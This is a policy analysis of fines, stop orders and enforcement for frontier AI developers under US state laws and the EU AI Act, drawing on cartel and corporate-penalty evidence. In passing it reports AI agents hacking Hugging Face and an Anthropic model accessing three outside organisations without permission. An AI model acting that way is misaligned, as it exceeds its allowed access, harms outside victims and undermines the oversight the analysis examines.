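Of the acts the state laws punish, breaking one's own framework is the closest to defection, because the framework sets out which tests and safeguards the developer will apply before a release. SB 53 holds a developer to its published framework and lists ten topics the framework must cover, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). For example, a developer must explain how it decides that a model could be catastrophic, but it can set that threshold wherever it likes.

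The ban on misleading statements about following the framework does the same. Illinois's auditors will check compliance with the whole law, but for safety measures they will mostly compare a company's conduct with its own document. The other duties do not depend on company policy. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in the other two states.

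A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's removal of its training pledge in February 2026 would be lawful if the developer met that requirement. OpenAI might not need to change its framework to relax its safeguards after a rival released a high-risk model, because the framework already allows for that. In both cases, a developer could stop restraining itself without paying a fine.

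New York's original bill banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Companies could not rewrite this rule, but the amended law does not include it. The EU's rules are closer to the original bill, since they require developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks, whatever the developers' own policies are.

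Raising the fine for breaking a framework could backfire as long as companies write their own frameworks. A developer facing a $1 billion fine for breaking a promise would have a strong reason to promise less, or to word its promises vaguely. Legislators would need to set minimum standards before they could safely raise the penalty.

Even so, compulsory publication could help developers in an assurance game. A company can weaken a voluntary policy without telling anyone, but under these laws its rivals should learn of a material change within a month. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when developers discover defection sooner. However, developers send their quarterly summaries of risks from models in internal use to state officials in confidence, so rivals learn nothing from them about unreleased models.

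Some developers escape the fines. A company that earned $400 million last year does not count as a large developer this year, no matter how capable its model is or how fast it is growing. Such a company might be a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up, the kind of developer with the strongest motive to race according to Roussel and colleagues' model. The framework also only has to cover models above the 10²⁶ threshold, so a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power could leave it out.

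### Fines in minutes and days of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's amended filing for its share sale, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Multiplying by four gives yearly rates of $68 billion and $40 billion. The table shows how long a company would take to bring in revenue equal to each fine at those rates and at $100 billion a year, which neither has reached.

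| Maximum fine | At $40 billion a year | At $68 billion a year | At $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation elsewhere) | 13 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | 39 minutes | 23 minutes | 16 minutes |
| $250,000 a day (Schatz-Warner) | 3.3 minutes of each day | 1.9 minutes of each day | 1.3 minutes of each day |
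| $100 million (SB 1047, if training compute cost $1 billion) | 22 hours | 13 hours | 9 hours |
| 3% of a year's turnover (EU) | 11 days | 11 days | 11 days |

In the first row, revenue of $100 billion a year is about $190,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals 5.3 minutes of revenue. A flat fine matters more to smaller companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which the state fines start to apply, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. Restoring the larger fines that New York originally planned would make little difference, since Anthropic would earn $30 million in about four hours.

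Revenue overstates what a company can afford to pay. A 3 percent fine would take 30 percent of a year's profit from a business that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter, so they would have to pay from money they had raised. Anthropic could do so easily after raising $81 billion in November. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. The same fine could therefore deter OpenAI more than Anthropic.

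A fine deters a violation only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. A company with turnover of $50 billion faces a maximum EU fine of $1.5 billion. If the chance of punishment is 30 percent, the expected penalty is $450 million, or 0.9 percent of turnover, so the fine deters only violations that would earn less than that. With the same chance of punishment, California's fine deters only violations that would earn less than $300,000.

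### Last year's turnover

The EU calculates its maximum fine from turnover in the preceding financial year, so the fine can be a much smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue. If revenue has grown fivefold since then, 3 percent of the old turnover is 0.6 percent of current revenue. With a 30 percent chance of that fine, the expected penalty is 0.18 percent of current revenue.

Anthropic has grown by more than that. Quartz (2026) put its 2025 revenue at $10 billion, but this looks too high. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company's annualized revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and just over $9 billion by January 2026. If growth was reasonably steady, revenue for 2025 was probably nearer $5 billion. The maximum EU fine for a decision made in 2026 would then be about $150 million, or $300 million if Quartz is right. At its third-quarter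 rate, Anthropic earns $150 million in 19 hours and $300 million in 39.

The discount may not last, because in EU competition law the preceding year is the year before the decision, not the year before the violation. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, the maximum fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. Anthropic earned more than $28 billion in the second and third quarters alone, and another quarter like the third would bring the total above $45 billion. By waiting until January, the Commission could then raise the maximum more than fourfold, to at least $1.35 billion.

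When a fine is a share of turnover, a company's growth can outweigh the discount it applies to a later fine. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, any company whose turnover grows faster than about 10 percent a year would find a later fine worse, unless it expected to win the race first.

Turnover is also a poor measure of what a developer gains by racing. If a developer belongs to a group that earns $400 billion a year from advertising, and the Commission counts the whole group's sales, the maximum fine is $12 billion. A specialist company with a better model and turnover of $10 billion would face a maximum of $300 million for the same violation, though it might gain more from a head start.

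### A release four weeks early

A hypothetical developer roughly the size of OpenAI, with annualized revenue of $50 billion and a valuation of $1.25 trillion, saves four weeks by skipping a test its own framework requires. The gain depends on how much a new model adds to sales, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3 gives a rough guide. TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth*, estimated that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $44.5 billion on August 27 to $50.4 billion on September 24.

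Some of that $5.9 billion rise would have happened without the model. If half of it came from the model, four extra weeks of sales would bring in about $230 million. If half of that was profit, the developer would gain about $115 million by releasing early.

The gain in company value could be much larger. Investors valued OpenAI at about 25 times its annualized revenue. If the head start won enough customers to raise revenue permanently by 1 percent, or $500 million a year, the same multiple would add $12.5 billion to the company's value. (This sum already includes future profits from those customers, so the two gains should not be added together.)

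The table assumes one four-week violation and training compute that cost $1 billion. The last column gives the chance of punishment at which the expected cost of the maximum fine would equal the $115 million profit.

| Penalty | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 30% chance | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.3 million | Cannot deter |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.9 million | Cannot deter |
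| Schatz-Warner, 28 days | $7 million | $2.1 million | Cannot deter |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | $30 million | Cannot deter |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | $90 million | 38% |
| EU, last year's turnover $10 billion | $300 million | $90 million | 38% |
| EU, last year's turnover $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $450 million | 8% |

At a 30 percent chance of punishment, only the EU fine based on the larger turnover would be large enough to deter the early release. None of the fines would deter a developer that expected to gain $12.5 billion in value, even if punishment were certain. Deterring it at a 30 percent chance would take a fine of about $42 billion, or 83 percent of the company's yearly revenue.

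New models do not always sell well. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and TickerTrends estimated that the company's annualized revenue rose by only $1.05 billion between October 2 and November 25. Landymore reports that insiders blamed weak sales on customers who had not increased their spending. If the new model had caused all of that rise, releasing it four weeks earlier would have added about $40 million in profit at the same margin. The larger EU fine would easily have outweighed that gain, but the gain is still 40 times California's maximum penalty.

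Sales may also be the smaller part of what frontier developers stand to gain. If winning the race to superintelligence were worth $10 trillion to a developer, an extra percentage point in its chance of winning would be worth $100 billion. That is 67 times the larger EU fine and far more than any fine stated in a law or bill.

### Which laws can stop a model

A stop order takes away the gain from a violation instead of fining the developer, so its effect does not depend on the developer's revenue in the way a fine's does. In the early-release case, each week on the market earns the developer about $29 million in profit. An order after one week would leave it with that profit, and each week that officials then kept the model off the market beyond its proper release date would cost it the same amount. For comparison, New York could collect a total of $28 million for ten separate violations.

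In the EU, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that these enforcement powers took effect on August 2. According to PPC Land, they begin a year later for models that were on the market before August 2025.

However, Article 93 refers to requests, and the penalty for ignoring one under Article 101 is the same 3 percent fine. Suppose a company with annual turnover of $50 billion makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and keeps half of those EU sales as profit. Leaving the EU market would cost it $5 billion a year, while the maximum fine for staying is $1.5 billion. If it expected only one fine, it would lose less by staying if the withdrawal was likely to last more than about four months. To get the model withdrawn, the Commission would have to be able to fine the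 company again for continuing, or find another way to remove the model. The power also covers only the European market, so a developer could still sell the model elsewhere and use it for research.

None of the three state laws provides for a stop order. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists injunctions among New York's remedies, but the penalty clause in the amended text provides only for fines. New York's law leaves existing remedies intact, so the attorney general might be able to seek an injunction under another law. The federal government has already used other powers to similar effect, as when export controls kept Anthropic's models suspended for weeks.

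Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government directly block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Violations would be easy to catch because a company can hardly hide a public release, but developers could more easily hide what they do with models internally. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing internal use, because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

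Anthropic has promoted a draft bill of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The state laws use almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but they only require a developer that finds such a risk to follow its own framework. Blocking a release might have little effect on a developer racing to automate its own research, unless the order also covered internal use.

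### The case for small fines

A $1 million fine is better suited to most of the duties in the state laws than the early-release case suggests. Suppose a company could save $200,000 in staff time by not writing a transparency report, with a 30 percent chance of being fined. The expected fine would be $300,000, which is enough to make it write the report. Compliance is probably cheap for the leading companies, since major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings. Latham & Watkins expects that companies prepared for the California and New York laws will need only "modest adjustments" to meet most of Illinois's rules.

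Anthropic supported SB 53, and developers' support may make a small fine more effective, as voting for the fine did in Tyran and Feld's experiment. A law that requires little extra from careful companies can also make companies that had not been publishing safety information start doing so, which lets the careful ones see what the others are doing.

The argument is weaker for incident reports. Writing one takes little time, but a report that a model had escaped control could alarm customers and investors. If the report reduced the value of a $1.25 trillion company by 0.1%, the loss would be $1.25 billion, while the fine for hiding the incident would be at most $3 million. The chance of exposure then matters more than the fine. California and Illinois increase that chance by protecting employees who report violations, but Gluck notes that New York's law has no such protection.

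Fines can also add up because the state laws set a maximum for each violation but do not define where one violation ends and the next begins. A prosecutor could count each missing document or each model separately, and might try to count each day. If courts accepted daily counting, the four-week case would cost up to $28 million in California and $82 million each in New York and Illinois. The total of $192 million would exceed the $115 million profit if punishment were certain, but at a 30 percent chance of punishment the expected fine would be less than the profit. Courts might well reject daily counting, since New York and Illinois set an explicit daily fine for failing to file a disclosure statement, which suggests that their legislators did not intend the larger fines to be daily.

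Published documents could make lawsuits a greater financial risk to a developer than fines. None of the three laws lets private citizens sue over a violation, but accident victims can still sue under ordinary liability law, and their case would be stronger if they could show that the company had ignored its own published safety policy. Suppose the early release added one percentage point to the chance of a $10 billion accident, and the published policy raised the victims' chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent. The developer's expected liability from the early release would rise from $20 million to $50 million. The extra $30 million is 30 times California's maximum fine, although the full $50 million is still less than half of the profit from releasing early.

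Customers could impose a larger penalty. A government or a bank might refuse to buy from a developer that a court had found in breach of its safety policy. If customers who provided 1 percent of the developer's $50 billion revenue left for a year, it would lose $250 million in profit at the same margin, more than twice what it gained. Even a small fine could therefore deter a developer if the court's finding would drive customers away.

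Evidence from 2026 gives some reason to doubt that customers would react so strongly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and its revenue that quarter was nearly 50 percent higher than in the previous one. Revenue might have grown even faster without the incident, and a court's finding of wrongdoing might worry buyers more than a company's own announcement.

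## What fines and enforcement have done to large companies' conduct

Frontier AI laws are too new to measure how well their penalties work. But governments have for decades punished large companies for price-fixing, fraud, pollution and privacy violations. Those cases provide rough estimates of how likely violators are to be punished and how much they actually lose, and some evidence on whether companies behave differently afterwards.

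### Inspections compared with punishment

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It sorted the methods into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Among the single methods, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and even that result depended on the type of study. Combinations worked more consistently, on both companies and individuals.

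This fits Becker's view that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, since inspections raise the chance. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, a policy essay on the review, also identifies more frequent inspections as particularly important. The result is a reason to doubt that raising a maximum fine will achieve much by itself, but it doesn't show that fines are useless. A study comparing larger fines with smaller ones, for example, can't show what companies would do without fines. The underlying studies also cover very different offences, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in this one.

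Antitrust authorities have recently relied more on a few large fines. According to the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), fines in the countries it surveyed rose to $7.7 billion in 2025, the highest total since 2021, while the number of decisions against companies fell from 341 to 279.

### How often authorities catch cartels

Cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or output, are a useful comparison for AI because the evidence is usually hidden inside the companies. Combe, Monnier and Legal (*Cartels*, 2008) studied every cartel the European Commission had convicted since 1969. If a cartel faces the same chance of detection every year, researchers can estimate that chance from how long cartels survive. An average of about seven years implies roughly 13 percent a year. Combe and colleagues estimated 12.9 to 13.3 percent, close to the 13 to 17 percent that Bryant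 and Eckard estimated for the United States in 1991.

A cartel with a 13 percent chance of getting caught each year has a 50 percent chance of getting caught within five years, but only a 24 percent chance within two. A developer that expected someone to win the AI race in two years would care mainly about the two-year chance.

These estimates apply only to cartels that authorities eventually catch. If half of all cartels were too well hidden ever to be found, a company that didn't know which kind it had joined would face a 6.5 percent chance of being caught in the first year, not 13 percent.

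Researchers have tried to estimate how many cartels go undetected and how much harm they do. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi used a method from ecology, in which biologists mark the animals they catch and estimate the whole population from how many marked ones they catch again. He concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. In *The economic impact of cartels and anti-cartel enforcement*, Davies and Ormosi (2014) used simulation to estimate that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, which would mean that detected cartels account for at most a third of the total harm.

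The 30 percent chance of punishment assumed earlier for releasing a model too soon therefore looks too high. At 30 percent, a fine of $383 million would cancel the developer's $115 million profit on average, but at 15 percent the fine would have to be $767 million.

Enforcement can work even when few cartels are detected, because fear of getting caught stops some companies from forming one. Davies and Ormosi estimate that this deterrence prevents at least twice as much harm as detection does. Davies, Harrington and Ormosi tested for deterrence by comparing illegal cartels with historical cartels that were legal. If enforcement works, few illegal cartels should raise prices very slightly, because the profit would not justify the risk, and few should raise them very steeply, because that would attract attention. The comparison supported both predictions. An AI law might similarly deter the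 least profitable violations first, while developers that still broke the rules tried to make their violations less conspicuous.

### Cartel fines and cartel profits

The European Commission bases a cartel fine on up to 30 percent of the company's yearly sales in the affected market, multiplied by the number of years the cartel lasted. It adds an "entry fee" of 15 to 25 percent of a year's sales, and the total cannot exceed 10 percent of the company's worldwide turnover. The fine grows with the length of the violation, whereas the American state AI laws set flat maximums.

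Economists disagree about whether cartel fines exceed the profits from collusion. Suppose a cartel earns an extra €10 million a year for six years and has a 15 percent chance of getting caught each year. Early studies would divide the total gain of €60 million by 15 percent and conclude that only a fine of €400 million would deter it. In *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?*, Allain and colleagues objected that the cartel runs the 15 percent risk every year. Its chance of getting caught over six years is 62 percent, so a fine of less than €100 million is enough. By their method, between 30 and 80 percent of the European Commission's cartel fines from 2005 to 2012 were large enough to deter.

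The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much cartels gain. Compass Lexecon (2024), an economics consultancy, cites research by Connor in which the median cartel raised prices by 25 percent. European courts that awarded damages against cartels found an average increase of 12 percent. The gain from skipping an AI safety test would be even harder to estimate, because it depends on future sales and on which developer ends up ahead.

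Few companies seem to return to price-fixing after a fine. Of 272 firms that the Commission fined between 2010 and 2019, it treated only seven as repeat offenders. The fines may have deterred the others from breaking the law again. But some may have hidden their next cartel better, or failed to form one because nobody trusted them. Authorities often forgive the first cartel member to confess, so former partners are likely to be wary of each other.

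### Losses beyond the fine

A fine could also make customers and investors trust a company less. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured this effect using British cases from 2001 to 2011. British regulators usually made a single announcement after setting the penalty, so the share price reacted to all the news at once. From 341 cases, the researchers selected 40 that involved listed companies and in which they found no earlier leaks or other news that could distort the result.

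Shares fell an average of 1.7 percent over the three days around the announcement, after adjusting for market movements. Fines and compensation averaged only 0.26 percent of a company's value. Armour and colleagues estimate that the damage to reputation was nearly nine times the fine.

The market's reaction, however, depended heavily on who was harmed. In the 26 cases where a company had wronged its own customers or investors, shares fell by 2.6 percent. In the other 14, where the harm fell on outsiders, for example through weak controls on money laundering, shares did not fall significantly. American studies show the same contrast. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that companies that had misled investors about their finances lost over seven times as much in reputation as in legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that after environmental violations, share value fell by about as much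 as the legal penalties, so little or none of the loss was due to reputation.

A 2.6 percent fall would wipe about $33 billion off a developer worth $1.25 trillion, far more than the fines in current AI laws. But a developer that took risks with the public's safety would mostly be endangering people who are not its customers, and investors might not react at all. The growth in OpenAI's revenue after its agents hacked Hugging Face is consistent with this. A developer that leaked its customers' data would probably lose more. Armour and colleagues also found that the loss of reputation was smaller for larger companies and did not depend on the size of the fine, so a higher fine would not necessarily increase it.

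Aguzzoni and colleagues found that the European Commission's antitrust actions reduced companies' market value by about 3 to 4.5 percent, and that fines explained less than a tenth of the loss. They thought most of the loss came from profits that the companies could no longer earn by breaking the law. If so, having to stop cost the companies several times as much as the fines did.

### Maximum fines, actual fines and collected fines

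Regulators rarely impose the largest fine the law allows. The table compares four European fines with the maximum, calculated from the company's turnover in the previous year.

| Fine | Amount | Legal maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, restrictions on Android phone makers (2018) | €4.3 billion | $11 billion | 45% |
| Meta, sending Europeans' data to the United States (2023) | €1.2 billion | $4.7 billion | 28% |
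| Apple, App Store rules (2025) | €500 million | $39 billion | 1.5% |
| Meta, choice over personalised advertising (2025) | €200 million | $16 billion | 1.4% |

The last two were the first fines under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest technology platforms. The Commission may have been cautious because the law was new and the companies were certain to appeal. It could have similar reasons with the AI Act. For a developer with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine of $1.5 billion would fall to about $22 million at Apple's percentage and to $675 million at Google's. With a 30 percent chance of punishment, only the larger fine would outweigh the $115 million profit from an early release.

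Companies can also delay or avoid payment. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which oversees many American technology companies in Europe, has imposed more than €4 billion in fines but collected only a small fraction, largely because the companies appealed. In 2022, after appeals, an EU court annulled the €1.06 billion antitrust fine imposed on Intel in 2009. Cartel fines hold up better on appeal. About a third of the court judgments on cartel appeals between 2005 and 2017 reduced the fine, but the reductions averaged only about €3 million, compared with an average cartel fine of about €320 million. An AI developer's appeal would probably be more like Intel's, because courts have decades of experience with cartels and almost none with frontier AI.

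### Facebook and Apple

Individual cases show in more detail how a company responds, but they are not a representative sample. Regulators choose which companies to pursue, and the cases leave out companies that obey the law because they fear a fine.

In July 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order about users' privacy. The fine was about 9 percent of the company's 2018 revenue. When news of the amount leaked, Facebook's shares rose nearly 2 percent, probably because investors had feared something worse. The company's revenue grew 27 percent in 2019.

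The law allowed fines of up to $42,530 per violation. If the FTC had counted one violation for each of the 87 million users whose data may have reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, the maximum would have been $3.7 trillion. Facebook therefore could not have predicted its fine from the legal maximum. The state AI laws also set fines per violation, so they leave the same uncertainty on a smaller scale.

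The settlement changed some of Facebook's internal practices by requiring privacy reviews of new products and regular certifications by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. But the company could still collect and combine personal data for targeted advertising, which provided nearly all its revenue. In 2023, the FTC accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of breaking the revised order too, which Meta disputed.

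The historical record probably overstates how much a fine based on past revenue would deter a frontier AI developer, because none of the companies in these studies and cases is known to have grown as fast as Anthropic while regulators were deciding how to punish it. Facebook's fine was 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, or 26 days of its 2019 revenue. If Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $5 billion, a fine of the same percentage would be $450 million, which the company earned in less than three days in the third quarter of 2026.

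Apple's response to two European regulators suggests that a penalty works better if it keeps growing until the violation ends. The Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems and charged it €5 million for each week it failed to comply, up to €50 million. Apple let the charges reach that limit in March 2022 and did not satisfy the authority until June.

In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Apple had 60 days to comply before the Commission could charge daily penalties. The Digital Markets Act caps these at 5 percent of average daily turnover, which for Apple was about $54 million a day, over 60 times the Dutch rate. Apple announced new rules on the last of the 60 days. It also appealed against the decision and announced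 new fees, which preserved some of the revenue that the old rules had protected.

Apple faced the fine and the threat of daily penalties at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. But the threat was larger, since 11 days of maximum penalties would have cost Apple more than the fine. The AI Act's article on fines for general-purpose models contains no such daily penalty. A developer that had already paid a fine might therefore have less reason than Apple did to end its violation.

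### Orders that limited the business itself

A regulator limited the growth of the American bank Wells Fargo after fines had failed to resolve problems with its conduct. In September 2016, authorities fined the bank $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened about two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The fine was about 0.2 percent of the bank's annual revenue. More misconduct came to light, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management and controls.

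On the next trading day, Wells Fargo's shares fell by 9 percent while the American market fell by 4 percent. The difference was worth roughly $16 billion, more than 80 times the 2016 fine. While the limit was in place, Wells Fargo's rival JPMorgan Chase grew from $2.5 trillion in assets to $4 trillion by the end of 2024. Wells Fargo replaced its leadership and rebuilt its controls before the Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025.

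The order took seven years to achieve this, and regulators found further violations in the meantime. The bank also paid several billion dollars in other penalties during those years, which probably contributed to the changes. But unlike a fine, the limit kept Wells Fargo from growing until it solved the problem. An enforced pace would have a similar effect on an AI developer. It would be harder to enforce, however, because a bank reports its assets every quarter under established accounting rules, and nobody has an equally reliable measure of an AI model's capability.

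At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Four weeks later, the service returned with clearer privacy notices, a check on users' ages and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. OpenAI made these changes long before the authority fined it over the matter in December 2024, although they were a small burden compared with delaying a frontier model.

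### The first enforcement of AI laws

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reported that the European Commission, which includes the office, confirmed the requests on September 1. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

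The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face hack and another incident from the summer, in which an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents at all. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on September 11 a Commission spokesman raised the option of recalling models in extreme cases. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined or restricted any developer under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

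These incidents provide little evidence of whether the AI Office can discover a hidden violation, because OpenAI had already made the Hugging Face hack public and both cases had victims outside the company. The office also has limited resources. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff, or about one for each company that received a request.

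Enforcement in California has gone less far. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and the hack caused neither. The attorney general does not appear to have sought any fine under the law by early December.

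SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check whether a developer follows its own framework, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Whistleblowers may be less help than supporters of California's AI law hoped. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people the law protects. Its special protections apply to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. From 2027, the state will publish only anonymised summaries of incident reports, according to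 the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Rivals may therefore not learn which developer had the problem.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable to the law. It describes SB 53 as a critical first step that empowers government bodies to check companies' safety claims. But it concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, a change that could happen largely inside a company.

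Verification can be expensive. According to Semafor, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. That is 40 percent of the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. If the state had to pay such costs, it would have little financial reason to investigate, which is the problem of the shirking regulator again. A newer California law creates a system of independent organisations that can test frontier models before release. These organisations could make it harder to release an untested model, but a developer might still use one internally before anyone outside had examined it.

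A developer that hides a violation inside the company is less exposed than a cartel in one respect, because no partner company can confess in return for leniency. But many employees of AI companies care about safety, and some developers have given outside evaluators access. These employees and evaluators may determine whether a violation is more or less likely to be detected than a cartel.

If a developer gained $115 million from a hidden violation and had only a 5 percent chance of being punished, it would take a fine of $2.3 billion to cancel the gain. That is more than the EU's maximum for a developer with turnover of $50 billion. Raising the chance of punishment from 5 to 30 percent would deter the developer as much as multiplying the fine by six.
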